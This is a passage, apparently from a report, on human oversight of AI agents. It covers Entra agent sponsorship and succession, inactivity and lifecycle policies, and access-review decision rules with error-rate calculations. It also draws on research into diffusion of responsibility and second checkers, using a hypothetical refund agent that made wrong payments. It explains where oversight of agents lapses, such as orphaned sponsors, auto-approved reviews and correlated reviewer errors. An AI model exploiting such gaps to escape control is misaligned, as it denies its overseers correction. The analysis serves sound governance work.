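A sponsor who changes jobs within the company is easier to miss than one who leaves. Microsoft promises automatic transfer only when a sponsor leaves the organisation. If Maya moves to marketing, she may remain the refund agent's sponsor for years unless the retailer adds the sponsorship tasks to its workflow for internal moves. A dynamic group handles this case better, because its rule removes Maya when the directory shows that she has left customer service, and she then loses the rights over the agent that the group gave her.

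Owners need a separate plan, because the succession process Microsoft describes covers only sponsors. If Priya is the only owner and leaves, Tom can still stop the agent, but only an administrator can restart it. Microsoft suggests assigning several owners as backup. A group cannot be an owner, so someone has to update the list by hand.

After any of these changes, the sponsor list shows only the agent's current sponsors. An investigator who looks up the refund agent in December might find the managing director and Tom, although Maya was its sponsor when it made the wrong payments. Entra's audit log tracks administrative changes, so the retailer needs to keep that log for as long as anyone might ask who the sponsor was, and the ownership record should cover this.

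### What happens if the new sponsor does nothing

Some of an agent's access may expire even if the managing director ignores the agent. Companies can grant access through an access package, a bundle of permissions that can have an end date. As that date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension. The request may then go to approvers, and the company needs a rule for combining their answers. If the sponsor does nothing, the package expires and the agent loses that access.

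If the managing director never responded, the refund agent would eventually lose access to the payment system. The retailer would discover that its agent had no attentive sponsor only after customers complained and somebody investigated, which is inconvenient but safe.

The protection covers only access that the company granted in this way. An agent can also inherit permissions from its blueprint, and Microsoft does not describe those as expiring when a sponsor does not respond. The agent could therefore lose access to one system and keep access to another. A company that expects its sponsors to change has good reason to put the riskiest permissions, such as issuing payments to customers, into packages with short terms.

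When an agent has several sponsors, the expiry of its access is a less reliable test of whether each of them is paying attention. If Tom requests an extension every six months, the agent keeps its access and the managing director never has to learn that it exists. That may be fine, since Tom is a sponsor too, but the retailer can't take the renewal as evidence that both sponsors checked the agent.

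### Finding agents that nobody answers for

Outside firms sell tools that search for lapsed sponsorship. Rencore's *Agent Identity* describes a tool that scans a company's Entra agent identities, daily by default. Rencore treats an identity as riskier if an owner or sponsor has a disabled account, reasoning that the identity has lost its functioning human oversight. That reasoning is too strong for an agent with several sponsors. If Maya's account is disabled but Tom's still works, the agent still has Tom as a sponsor. Counting the sponsors with working accounts would be a better measure, although it would still count a managing director who has a working account but doesn't know the agent exists.

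Microsoft has begun testing its own rules. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a preview feature called lifecycle policies, which let administrators require a minimum number of sponsors and make people reconfirm an agent periodically. The policies can include notifications, grace periods and enforcement actions. As recently as 12 May, Microsoft staff (2026) told customers that organisations could require such reviews but still had to handle them manually. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* likewise describes automated management of agents, from setup to removal, as a public preview.

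EntraDiff's summary does not specify what Entra does when an agent has too few sponsors. If Entra only sends reminders, a company could keep running the agent without the required minimum. If Entra disables the agent, one resignation could halt the retailer's refunds, so it would be sensible to appoint three sponsors where the policy requires two.

Even strict enforcement of a minimum number of sponsors would miss some failures. Suppose the retailer requires two sponsors and Maya leaves. Entra transfers her sponsorship to the managing director, so the agent still has two sponsors and meets the requirement. Only reconfirmation would reveal the problem, because the managing director would have to respond. Reconfirmation therefore looks like the more useful of the two requirements, provided that each sponsor has to answer separately.

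Another preview feature handles inactive agents. In March, staff at Microsoft (2026) said that Agent 365 could not yet notify an owner when an agent went unused. EntraDiff now describes a default inactivity policy that administrators can switch on. Entra notifies the agent's owners after 60 days without activity, which gives them 30 days to respond before it disables the identity at 90 days. It deletes the identity after 455 days of inactivity.

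These intervals matter for seasonal work. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that handles returned Christmas presents and finishes on 31 January 2026. Entra would notify the owners on 1 April and disable the agent on 1 May. When the next season began in January 2027, the agent would still exist, but an owner or administrator would need to re-enable it. Otherwise, Entra would delete it on 1 May 2027.

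The notice goes to the owners, which is odd because the sponsor decides whether an agent should continue to exist, and an agent may have no owner. Administrators can name fallback recipients, and a company that shares sponsorship would benefit from making sure the message reaches the sponsors.

The inactivity policy would never catch the refund agent, because it works every day. An orphaned agent is dangerous because it is still working, so a search for idle agents finds the less dangerous ones. Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* recommends the more direct remedy of reassigning an agent and starting a fresh review whenever its ownership changes. That would have brought the refund agent's £2,000 limit to the managing director's attention in the week Maya left.

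Finding the right person can be difficult even when every agent has one. Microsoft tells administrators who are investigating an agent in Foundry to check the owners in its registration, then the owners and sponsors in Entra, and then the people with permissions over the cloud resources it runs on. Each list can name different people, and any of them may be out of date after someone leaves. Microsoft recommends this search because administrators can stop an agent, but its owners understand what stopping it would do. It advises contacting the owners first when an agent misbehaves without posing a security risk, and stopping the agent only if the behaviour is actively harmful. An agent paying out wrong refunds at up to £16,700 an hour meets that condition, so the administrator should stop it before checking the three lists.

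## How do review workflows combine the decisions of several reviewers?

One person can stop the refund agent, but several people often decide on its access and settings, and they may disagree. A decision rule combines their answers into one outcome. Two companies can both report that two people review every permission, but one may keep a permission if either reviewer approves it, while the other may remove it if either objects.

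### From invitation to result

Suppose 12 employees belong to a directory group whose members can read the refund agent's payment records. The retailer wants Maya and Tom to check every quarter who still needs this. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains the reviewers' side of such an access review in Entra, and Microsoft has separate instructions for the administrator who sets it up. The review runs as follows:

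1. The administrator chooses the group, the reviewers, how long the review stays open and how often it recurs. The reviewers can be named people, the group's owners, the members' managers or the members themselves.
2. Entra takes a snapshot of the membership and emails the reviewers. Anyone who joins the group later has to wait for the next review.
3. For each member, a reviewer selects Approve, Deny or Don't know, and may have to give a reason. "Don't know" leaves the access in place.
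4. Halfway through, Entra can send a reminder, which also goes to reviewers who have already finished.
5. Reviewers can change their answers until the review closes.
6. Entra then removes the members whose recorded answer is Deny, if the administrator has switched on automatic application. Otherwise somebody has to apply the results by hand.

The snapshot also fixes the list of reviewers. If Maya is a reviewer because she owns the group, and she transfers ownership halfway through the review, Entra still treats her as the reviewer, and her successor can't review until the next round.

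A denial does not take effect until the review closes. If Maya denies someone on the first day of a ten-day review, that person keeps access for all ten days unless an administrator ends the review early. Some denials have no effect. Microsoft warns that Entra cannot remove people from a group that it copies from a company's own Windows directory server. Someone who gets access through a group nested inside the reviewed one also keeps it. The retailer should therefore check after the review that the people it denied have lost their access.

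### Whose answer counts

In Microsoft's example of conflicting answers, Alice approves a person's access, Bob then denies it before the review closes, and Entra records the denial because it came last. Simons (2022), a Microsoft vice president, writes in *Achieve a least privilege model using Azure AD's new multi-stage access reviews* that such reviewers have equal weight. (Azure AD is Entra's former name.) They are equal only in the sense that either can give the last answer. Alice can overrule Bob by answering again, so reviewers who disagree each have a reason to wait until just before the review closes.

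When several people review the same item in Veza's access-management software, the first person to act completes the task. Veza's *The Power of Multi-Level User Access Reviews* calls this "first decision wins." Veza considers it convenient when any one of several people is entitled to decide, such as the administrators of one system. The rule suits reviewers who would mostly give the same answer, because when they disagree, the outcome depends on who acts first.

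Companies can also ask reviewers to decide in sequence. Entra allows up to three stages, and decisions in a later stage overwrite earlier ones. The effect depends on which people the administrator sends on to the next stage. If everyone goes on, the last stage decides. If only approved people go on, a denial in the first stage is final, so access needs approval at every stage. If only denied people go on, a first-stage approval is final and the second stage works like an appeal. In Microsoft's example, a review forwards only denied and unreviewed people, so Jane, who was approved in the first stage, keeps her access without further review.

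Veza's two-level reviews need approval at both levels by default, and a rejection at either is final. Administrators can choose "unanimous rejection", which keeps access if either level approves it, or "last decision", which leaves the outcome to the second level. According to Veza's *Multi-Level Review*, the company has enabled two-level reviews only for some customers.

A more general rule is k-of-n approval, in which any k of n eligible people must approve. If only Maya, Tom and Luis can approve changes, the retailer's rule for changes is two-of-three. Veza's default is two-of-two. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, lets a project require a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a change.

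### What each rule does to mistakes

A reviewer can mistakenly keep a permission that nobody needs or remove one that somebody needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reviewer keeps an unneeded permission 30% of the time and removes a needed one 10% of the time, and that reviewers make mistakes independently.

If the last answer counts, the error rates are the same as for a single reviewer, who keeps 30% of unneeded permissions and removes 10% of needed ones. If both reviewers must approve, an unneeded permission stays only when both wrongly approve it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Both correctly approve a needed permission 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the company wrongly removes 19%. If one approval is enough, an unneeded permission is removed only when both reviewers reject it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so 51% remain. The company loses a needed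 permission only when both wrongly reject it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

For any number of reviewers, let a be the chance that one reviewer approves. The chance that at least k of n approve is:

P(keep) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · aⁱ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Setting a to 0.3 gives the share of unneeded permissions that the company keeps. Setting a to 0.9 gives the share of needed permissions it keeps, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share it wrongly removes.

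| Rule | Unneeded permissions wrongly kept | Needed permissions wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| First or last of two answers counts | 30% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 9% | 19% |
| Either may approve | 51% | 1% |
| Two of three must approve | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Among these rules, only two-of-three reduces both kinds of mistake, but it takes a third person's time. The others reduce one kind and increase the other, so the choice between them depends on how much harm each mistake does. If 200 of 1,000 permissions are unneeded, a single reviewer leaves 60 of those in place and removes 80 needed ones. When two reviewers must both approve a permission, 18 unneeded ones remain and 152 needed ones are removed. The stricter rule keeps 42 fewer unneeded permissions but removes 72 more needed ones, so it is worth having only if wrongly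 keeping a permission does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as wrongly removing one. That is likely for permission to pay customers, but much less so for permission to read the returns policy.

These results depend on the reviewers judging independently. If the second reviewer always copies the first, every two-person rule leaves 30% of unneeded permissions in place and removes 10% of needed ones, the same as one reviewer. Even partial copying removes much of the benefit. If the second reviewer copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, requiring both to approve leaves 19.5% of unneeded permissions in place and removes 14.5% of needed ones. The figures also assume that people try as hard in a group as they do alone, which psychologists have reason to doubt.

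Reviewers can copy the same source without seeing each other's answers. Microsoft Entra can recommend approval for anyone who has signed in during the past 30 days, and reviewers can accept the recommendations for all unreviewed users at once. If Maya and Tom both do so, their decisions are not independent. Regular sign-ins also show only that someone uses an account, and that use may be the problem if the person moved to another team in the spring.

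Reviewers may also know different things. Veza recommends pairing an employee's manager, who knows what the job requires, with the application's owner, who knows how risky the access is. The pairing helps because the owner can catch risks the manager would miss, but it makes the 9% figure too optimistic. If a permission is unneeded because the employee changed jobs, the owner may have no way to know and will approve it almost every time, so the error rate stays close to the manager's own 30%.

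### Seeing earlier answers, and waiting for them

In multi-stage reviews, the administrator decides whether later reviewers see earlier decisions. Microsoft advises hiding them if reviewers are supposed to work independently. However, its guide to these reviews describes a three-stage review in which the administrator hides earlier decisions, but lists settings that show them to later reviewers. An administrator who copied those settings would lose the independence that the text describes. The guide also has an example in which the listed settings hide earlier decisions that, according to the description, later reviewers can see.

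Hiding earlier decisions from the next reviewer achieves little if only approved items move on, because that reviewer can infer that a colleague approved everything on the list. In the example of 1,000 permissions, the first reviewer passes on 720 needed permissions and 60 unneeded ones. The unneeded share falls from 20% to about 8%, and a reviewer who finds ten good entries in a row may start to skim. Veza describes its two levels as approving independently, even though its second-level reviewers see the first level's decisions and comments.

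Sharing what earlier reviewers know is still useful. Maya may have heard that an employee is about to change teams, which Tom could not find in the directory. The retailer could give Tom the facts Maya has gathered but hide her verdict until he has entered his own.

Reviewing in sequence also takes longer. Entra keeps each stage open for its full length unless an administrator closes it, so three 14-day stages take 42 days, and anyone denied in the first stage keeps access throughout. In Veza, a first-level reviewer can trigger removal immediately by signing off a rejection. A sequence does reduce the later reviewers' work, from 1,000 permissions to 780 in the example. It also gives each group its own turn, whereas simultaneous reviewers in Entra can accidentally overwrite one another's decisions.

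### When nobody answers

If neither Maya nor Tom responds, Entra applies a default that the administrator chose when setting up the review. The default can leave the access unchanged, approve it, remove it, or follow the system's recommendation. Microsoft warns that if results apply automatically and the reviewers fail to respond, choosing removal or the system's recommendations could take away all access to a resource. Veza may also reject undecided items at the due date, depending on the customer's settings.

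The default for unanswered items can matter as much as the decision rule. Suppose a single reviewer with the error rates above leaves 20% of items unanswered. If silence means approval, the company wrongly keeps 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of unneeded permissions and wrongly removes 8% of needed ones. If silence means removal, it wrongly keeps 24% and wrongly removes 28%.

In a multi-stage review, reviewers may respond at one stage but not the next. Suppose Maya approves an employee's access in the first stage and Tom never responds in the second. Microsoft says the default applies only to people whom no reviewer has reviewed, which suggests that Maya's approval stands and the employee keeps access with one approval instead of the required two. However, Microsoft's guide also describes a three-stage review in which only people approved at all three stages keep their access. The retailer should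 test a two-stage review with a dummy account before relying on it.

*PowerShell Setup*, a community guide to governing agents in Entra, warns that a review can show 100% completion when nobody responded and Entra approved every item automatically. The guide's scripts flag reviews whose decisions came from automatic approval. A manager who sees only completion rates would rank such a review above one in which Maya had carefully decided 11 of 12 cases. The share of items that a person decided is a better measure, and the retailer needs to keep the review history to calculate it.

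### Can these reviews cover an agent's own permissions?

The group in the example contains people, but the retailer also has to decide what the refund agent itself is allowed to access. Entra's ordinary reviews may not help with this, because Microsoft describes group and application reviews as covering "user objects". That term appears to exclude agent identities, though it might include the separate user accounts that some agents have.

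Reviews of privileged roles go further, because administrators can limit them to service principals, the accounts that programs use. The company needs an extra licence for this, and the administrator must select the reviewers, since the options to ask managers or account holders apply only to people. The instructions refer to machine accounts in general, but Microsoft's guide to agents' access lists agent identities separately from service principals, so the retailer cannot assume that its agent would appear in such a review.

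The best-documented control is the expiring access package. An administrator can require one, two or three stages of approval for each request. Microsoft refers to "an approver" accepting the request, which suggests that one person per stage is enough, but it does not say so explicitly.

A company may also be able to review an agent's access packages periodically, but this is less certain. Microsoft's *Create an access review of an access package in entitlement management* describes reviews of "users who have active assignments", and Microsoft's overview of agent governance covers approvals, expiry and sponsors but does not describe a periodic review. *Portal Walkthrough*, from the same community project as *PowerShell Setup*, does give instructions for a quarterly review of agents' packages. The sponsor reviews the access, a governance group steps in if there is no sponsor, and Entra removes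 the access if nobody responds. A company should try these steps on a test agent first.

In the walkthrough, the agent's sponsor approves a package first and the head of AI governance approves it second, but sponsors are also told to request packages for their agents. A sponsor who does both approves their own request, so only the second approval is a real check. Because the retailer has two sponsors, it can avoid this by having Tom make the request and Maya approve it.

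### Reviews, changes and single actions

Even a thorough access review could have missed the new refund limit, because the agent had permission to pay refunds both before and after Priya's change. The retailer therefore needs separate rules for periodic access reviews, changes to the agent, and individual payments while the agent runs.

Two-of-three approval is a good choice for the periodic review of the payment permission, because the retailer has weeks to collect the answers and the rule reduces both kinds of mistake. Neither Entra's stages nor Veza's two levels count votes this way, so the retailer would have to count them itself or settle for two stages that must both approve. If nobody answers, the retailer should warn someone who can extend the permission and then let it end unless it is extended, because a pause in refunds is the less harmful mistake. One well-informed reviewer is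 enough for a permission to read the returns policy.

A change such as the higher limit calls for more caution. If the reviewers refuse it or don't respond, the £200 limit stays in force. With the same invented error rates, two-of-three approval would let through 21.6% of bad changes, and unanimity only 2.7%. Unanimity would also block 27.1% of good changes, but Priya can revise a proposal and resubmit it. Unanimity seems worth the delay for a change that raises the possible loss tenfold.

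It would not have helped here, because Maya, Tom and Luis all approved. If their judgements were independent, all three would approve only about one in every 37 bad changes. If this change was a mistake, they more likely relied on the same description from Priya, or each expected the others to check. The retailer could instead ask each of them a different question and let each veto the change on that question. Maya would decide whether customers need larger refunds, Tom how much the retailer can afford to lose in a weekend, and Luis how a fraudster might exploit the new limit. Priya should not approve her own change. Veza similarly prevents the same person from reviewing an item at both levels. If Priya edits the change after someone has approved it, the approvals should start again.

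Approval of a single action has to be much faster. Suppose the agent must ask before paying any refund over £500, and its request goes to an approval pool of ten customer service staff. The first answer should count, since a customer is waiting and everyone in the pool can judge a refund. But a pool that works this way offers no more protection than one reviewer. If all 400 wrong refunds were over £500 and each approver made the wrong call 30% of the time, about 120 would still go out, costing up to £240,000. Requiring two independent approvals would cut that to about 36 refunds and up to £72,000. The retailer might reasonably require one approval for refunds up to £1,000 and two for larger ones. If nobody answers, the payment should wait.

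A refusal also has to close the request. If the agent can resubmit the same refund and reach a different reviewer, the rule in effect becomes "either may approve". The chance that a wrong refund is approved then rises from 30% on one attempt to 51% over two and about 66% over three.

Another weakness of the pool is that nobody in it sees the whole pattern. If the 400 requests were spread evenly, each person would handle 40 over the weekend and might dismiss a few odd ones as chance. The retailer should count refusals across the pool and alert Luis when they rise sharply, because he can stop the payments altogether.

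## Do people do less when a duty is shared, and do second checkers help?

A second reviewer adds most when both people try as hard as they would alone, but psychologists have evidence that people sometimes try less when others share the duty. This tendency to do less, or to feel less answerable, is called diffusion of responsibility. With the refund agent, an alarm might ring on several phones and everyone might leave it to a colleague, or three people might approve a change after each reading it less carefully than usual.

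### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose the 3 a.m. alarm reaches several people at once. Any of them can stop the agent, and none can see whether a colleague has already responded. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models such a situation as a game. One volunteer is enough to secure a benefit U for everybody, and whoever volunteers bears a burden K, which is smaller than U. In the retailer's case, U is how much each person values an end to the wrong refunds, and K is the trouble of getting up and perhaps explaining a false alarm. Each person would rather get up than let the refunds continue, but would most like somebody else to get up.

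The best choice depends on what the others do. If the players are alike and cannot coordinate, the usual solution is a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Everyone ignores the alarm with the same probability, q, and nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour. With N people, q follows from comparing the two choices:

1. Someone who volunteers receives U − K for certain.
2. Someone who ignores the alarm receives U unless all N − 1 colleagues ignore it too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). The expected payoff is therefore U × (1 − q^(N−1)).
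3. People will choose at random only if both choices pay equally well. Setting U − K equal to U × (1 − q^(N−1)) gives q^(N−1) = K/U.

Each person therefore ignores the alarm with probability:

q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts if all N people ignore it, which has probability:

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose the burden of volunteering is a fifth of the benefit it secures, so K/U = 0.2. A person alone always acts, because U − K is better than getting nothing. The formulas give the other rows.

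| People who get the alarm | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

In this model, the group becomes less reliable as it grows, because the chance that nobody acts rises towards K/U, which is 20% here. Individuals don't benefit from having colleagues either, since each gets an average payoff of U − K, the same as someone who always volunteers.

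The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same to gain and lose, considers only their own interests, and decides at the same moment without talking to the others. Real colleagues can post "I'm on it" in a chat channel, and a button that shows the whole team who has taken the alarm would remove much of the problem. Colleagues can also wait a few minutes to see whether somebody else responds. Waiting is less serious than never acting, but the refund agent can lose up to £16,700 an hour in the meantime.

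The game also has equilibria in which one particular person volunteers and the rest do not. A group cannot easily settle on one by chance, because nobody knows who the volunteer is. Naming Luis solves the problem without changing what anyone stands to gain or lose. He gets up because he knows nobody else will, and the others go back to sleep because they know he will.

This works only if Luis hears the alarm. Suppose that everyone sleeps through one alarm in ten, and everyone knows this. If only Luis is expected to respond, 10% of alarms go unanswered. With two people and no agreed order, the figure is still only 4%, because in equilibrium each responds more often when awake to make up for the chance that the other is asleep. With five people, the same reasoning gives 13%. If Tom is the named deputy and steps in whenever Luis hasn't responded, the figure falls to 1%, provided that they sleep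 through alarms independently. In this model, one named person is therefore more reliable than a large group, and a named person with a named deputy is more reliable than either.

Real people do not follow the formula closely, so the percentages are not forecasts. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of 3 to about 100 people, each of whom played the game once. Willingness to volunteer neither rose nor fell steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering discouraged people only in the smallest groups. Neither finding fits the mixed equilibrium. Earlier experiments did find less volunteering in larger groups, but more overall than the equilibrium predicts.

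*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) instead models volunteering as less of a burden on each person when more people join in. If that burden is low enough, a larger group may be more likely to get what it needs. This model might fit the work on Monday, when several people can share the job of contacting customers about wrong refunds, but it doesn't fit the alarm, because a second person who gets up to press the same button saves the first one no effort.

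### Each person may do less while the group does more

Diekmann linked the failure to volunteer to diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968. In their experiments on emergencies, people were less likely to help when more bystanders were present.

That finding is about each bystander's chance of helping, but a victim needs only one person to help. If someone alone would help 80% of the time, and each person in a group of four would help 50% of the time, the chance that at least one of the four helps is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The victim is then safer with the group, even though each person does much less. The volunteer's dilemma predicts that a larger group is less likely to produce any help, because it assumes that individual effort falls much more steeply. Evidence that individuals hold back therefore doesn't by itself show that the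 retailer should have fewer sponsors.

Psychologists call the effect social loafing when it occurs on tasks that need continuous effort. In experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled a rope less hard with others than alone. According to the review in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when a partner performs well, and when their work merely duplicates someone else's. Two sponsors who read the same refund log and answer for one joint target could meet all of these conditions.

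Working in a group can also increase effort. Cymek notes that people sometimes do better at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, compete with colleagues when individual results are visible, or work harder to make up for a weak partner. So whether Maya and Tom check more or less together than alone depends partly on how the retailer sets up their work.

### Two people watching one automated system

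Experiments on industrial automation come closest to overseeing an agent. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automatic system diagnosed 144 situations, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two raw readings. They also had two other tasks. The researchers told some participants that they alone were responsible for monitoring the system, and told others that a crewmate at the next workstation was monitoring it too and that only the pair's joint performance would count.

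People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while people with a crewmate checked 85. The gap widened during the session, as those with a crewmate checked slightly less over time and those working alone checked slightly more. Counting each diagnosis that either member checked, pairs checked an average of 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

With only 36 participants, that result is weak evidence that the second person added nothing. A rough calculation suggests that two people checking independently, each at the solo rate, would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The pairs therefore seem to have lost about half of the possible gain to loafing.

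The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they were or how liable they felt for the result. If the same is true at the retailer, asking Maya and Tom whether they feel responsible for the agent would be a poor way to find out whether they are checking it.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a larger follow-up project, tested in two experiments whether expecting individual feedback would help. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's results to matter found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pairs again did no better than one person. People who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

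In the earlier example, each reviewer catches 70% of unneeded permissions, so two reviewers who judge independently and must both approve a permission let through 9% of the unneeded ones. If sharing the work makes each reviewer catch a quarter fewer, each catches 52.5%, and the pair lets through about 23%. That is still better than the 30% that one reviewer lets through, but it loses about two-thirds of the benefit of adding a second reviewer.

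The retailer could probably recover some of it by telling Maya and Tom that each will see their own results. A record that shows only "approved by the sponsors" cannot give them this feedback because it does not identify which sponsor opened the payment log or missed the error.

### Checking one after the other

The results are more favourable to second checkers when people work in sequence, as they usually do in approvals. Cymek's participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare letter E hidden among Fs and visual noise. They had to move a sharpening tool over the blurry images to see anything, and the tool recorded how much of each image they inspected and for how long.

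In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither inspector put in less effort. Pairs found about 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 per person.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that appeared to come from their partner but came from a script. The script marked every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the rest. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their work, spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly different from second inspectors. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found about a third of the nine targets, much like people working alone, and the combined pairs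 found about two-thirds.

Seeing a colleague's verdict had a worse effect in an earlier study in which people had several tasks at once. Cymek reports that second checkers in that study made far less effort when they received the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, although pairs still found more defects than individuals. In a study of document checking, people spent less time and missed more errors when they checked after a highly reliable colleague, but not when they checked after a less reliable one.

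An approver at the retailer is likely to be busy, and most requests that a colleague has already approved will be fine. Second checkers have reduced their effort most under these conditions, which strengthens the case for hiding Maya's verdict from Tom until he has answered. However, the experiments do not show that a second check is worthless unless it is blind. It is also somewhat reassuring that first reviewers did not make less effort when they knew someone would check after them.

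### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades. Before one nurse gives a high-risk drug, another confirms details such as the patient and the dose. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies of this practice, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 investigated whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

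A later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), helps to explain the uncertainty. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Only 36 (1%) were checked independently. Another 3,296 (92.5%) had a "primed" check, in which one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose she had already worked out. The other 231 had no check or an incomplete one.

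Where the policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study found no clear benefit but does not rule out a useful one. Nurses complied so often that there were few unchecked doses for comparison, and too few of the checks were independent to show much about whether independent checks work.

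Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for those without a second check. People may check better when they see a reason to, which would be a reason not to make every approval compulsory. But the doses nurses chose to check may have differed from the rest in other ways. Double-checking took an average of 6.4 minutes per dose, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

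Even a check that covers the right step can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 mistakes that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

Some evidence supports double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that it reduced the risk of missed doses by 30%. A second person may spot a missed dose more easily than a miscalculated one, because noticing an empty box on a chart does not require repeating the arithmetic.

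*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why the checks often fall short, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the causes. It also warns that a completed form does not prove that anyone checked independently. The retailer's approval records have the same weakness. If Priya tells Luis that she has tested the new refund limit and he clicks Approve, the log contains both names even though only Priya tested it.

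### Naming one code reviewer instead of a team

Software companies can test shared duties on a larger scale than hospitals can. At Meta, an engineer who changes the company's code must get at least one reviewer to accept the change. The engineer can request a review from a whole team instead of one person. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that team members were leaving these requests to one another.

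An experiment at Meta split about 12,500 authors evenly into two groups. In one group, requests to a team worked as before. In the other, Meta's software also assigned each request to one person, picked at random from its three highest-ranked reviewers. Naming someone cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers did not spend significantly less time looking at each change, which suggests that they were not rushing.

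One developer worried that these assignments would take time away from other reviews, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant difference in the time taken for changes that already had a named reviewer.

This is among the best evidence that naming a person makes a difference, because a random process decided who got a named reviewer. However, the experiment measured speed, not how many faults reviewers caught. The software also chose someone likely to know the work, so naming a random member of the team might have achieved less. Because the team remained assigned to the request, the experiment supports having a primary reviewer within a group, but it did not test replacing the group with one person.

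One drawback is that software or managers may keep naming the same few experts. In another experiment, with about 28,000 authors, Rigby and colleagues gave preference to less busy reviewers. The workload of the top-ranked candidate fell by about 18%. But authors picked that candidate for 20% of changes instead of 30%, often passing over someone who was available but did not know the code well. Review speed did not change.

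Past ownership of the code was also a weak predictor of who would review it. In the recommendation model, the number of earlier changes a candidate had made to the same files contributed about 5% of the predictive power, while the time the candidate had spent looking at the author's work contributed about 34%. These shares are rough because several of the measures overlap, and they concern who reviews code, not how well. Still, they suggest that the person listed as owner may not be the one who normally checks the code. The NHS scheme had a similar problem when it named a doctor the patient did not usually see.

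### When extra people make a system less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding people to protect a dangerous facility can make it less safe. The first of his three reasons is that a single event can defeat several safeguards at once. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back each other up. The three approvals for the refund limit had the same weakness if everyone relied on Priya's description of the change.

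People can make the same mistakes without sharing a document or even meeting. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) had people make cancer diagnoses separately and then grouped their answers into imaginary committees. Without help from AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and the committees 70.5%. The committees would have reached 75.6% if people's errors had been independent, so overlapping errors removed about two-thirds of the expected gain. Loafing could not have caused this, because the participants didn't know about the committees.

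In this experiment, the score for errors that people had in common fell from 47.1 to 25.7 when they had help from a shared AI tool during the task. A less accurate tool could instead give everyone the same wrong answers, so the retailer cannot assume that reviewers who all consult the same assistant are independent.

Sagan's second reason is that people make less effort when they know others are checking. In his calculation, as summarised by Cymek and colleagues, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than one person if each added person reduces individual reliability by about 15%. Larger crews do worse and eventually become less reliable than a single operator.

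Suppose one person alone catches 90% of failures, and each added colleague lowers everyone's individual catch rate by 13.5 percentage points (15% of 90%). Two people together would catch 94.5% of failures, three 94.9%, four 93.5% and five 89.3%. The third person adds almost nothing, and five people do slightly worse than one.

The loss in the automation experiments was closer to 25% for the first added person. At that rate, if two people would each catch 90% alone, each catches only 67.5% when paired, and together they catch 89.4%, slightly less than either would alone. Two people who would each catch 70% alone improve to about 77% as a pair. A second checker therefore helps more with work that one person does fairly badly, such as judging an unusual refund, than with a simple check that one careful person almost always gets right.

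Sagan's third reason is that people take larger risks when they rely on the extra safeguards. If Priya proposed a £2,000 limit instead of £500 because three colleagues would look at it, then having reviewers made her proposal more dangerous. Calculations of how well reviewers catch mistakes don't include this added risk.

### How much of this applies to AI agents?

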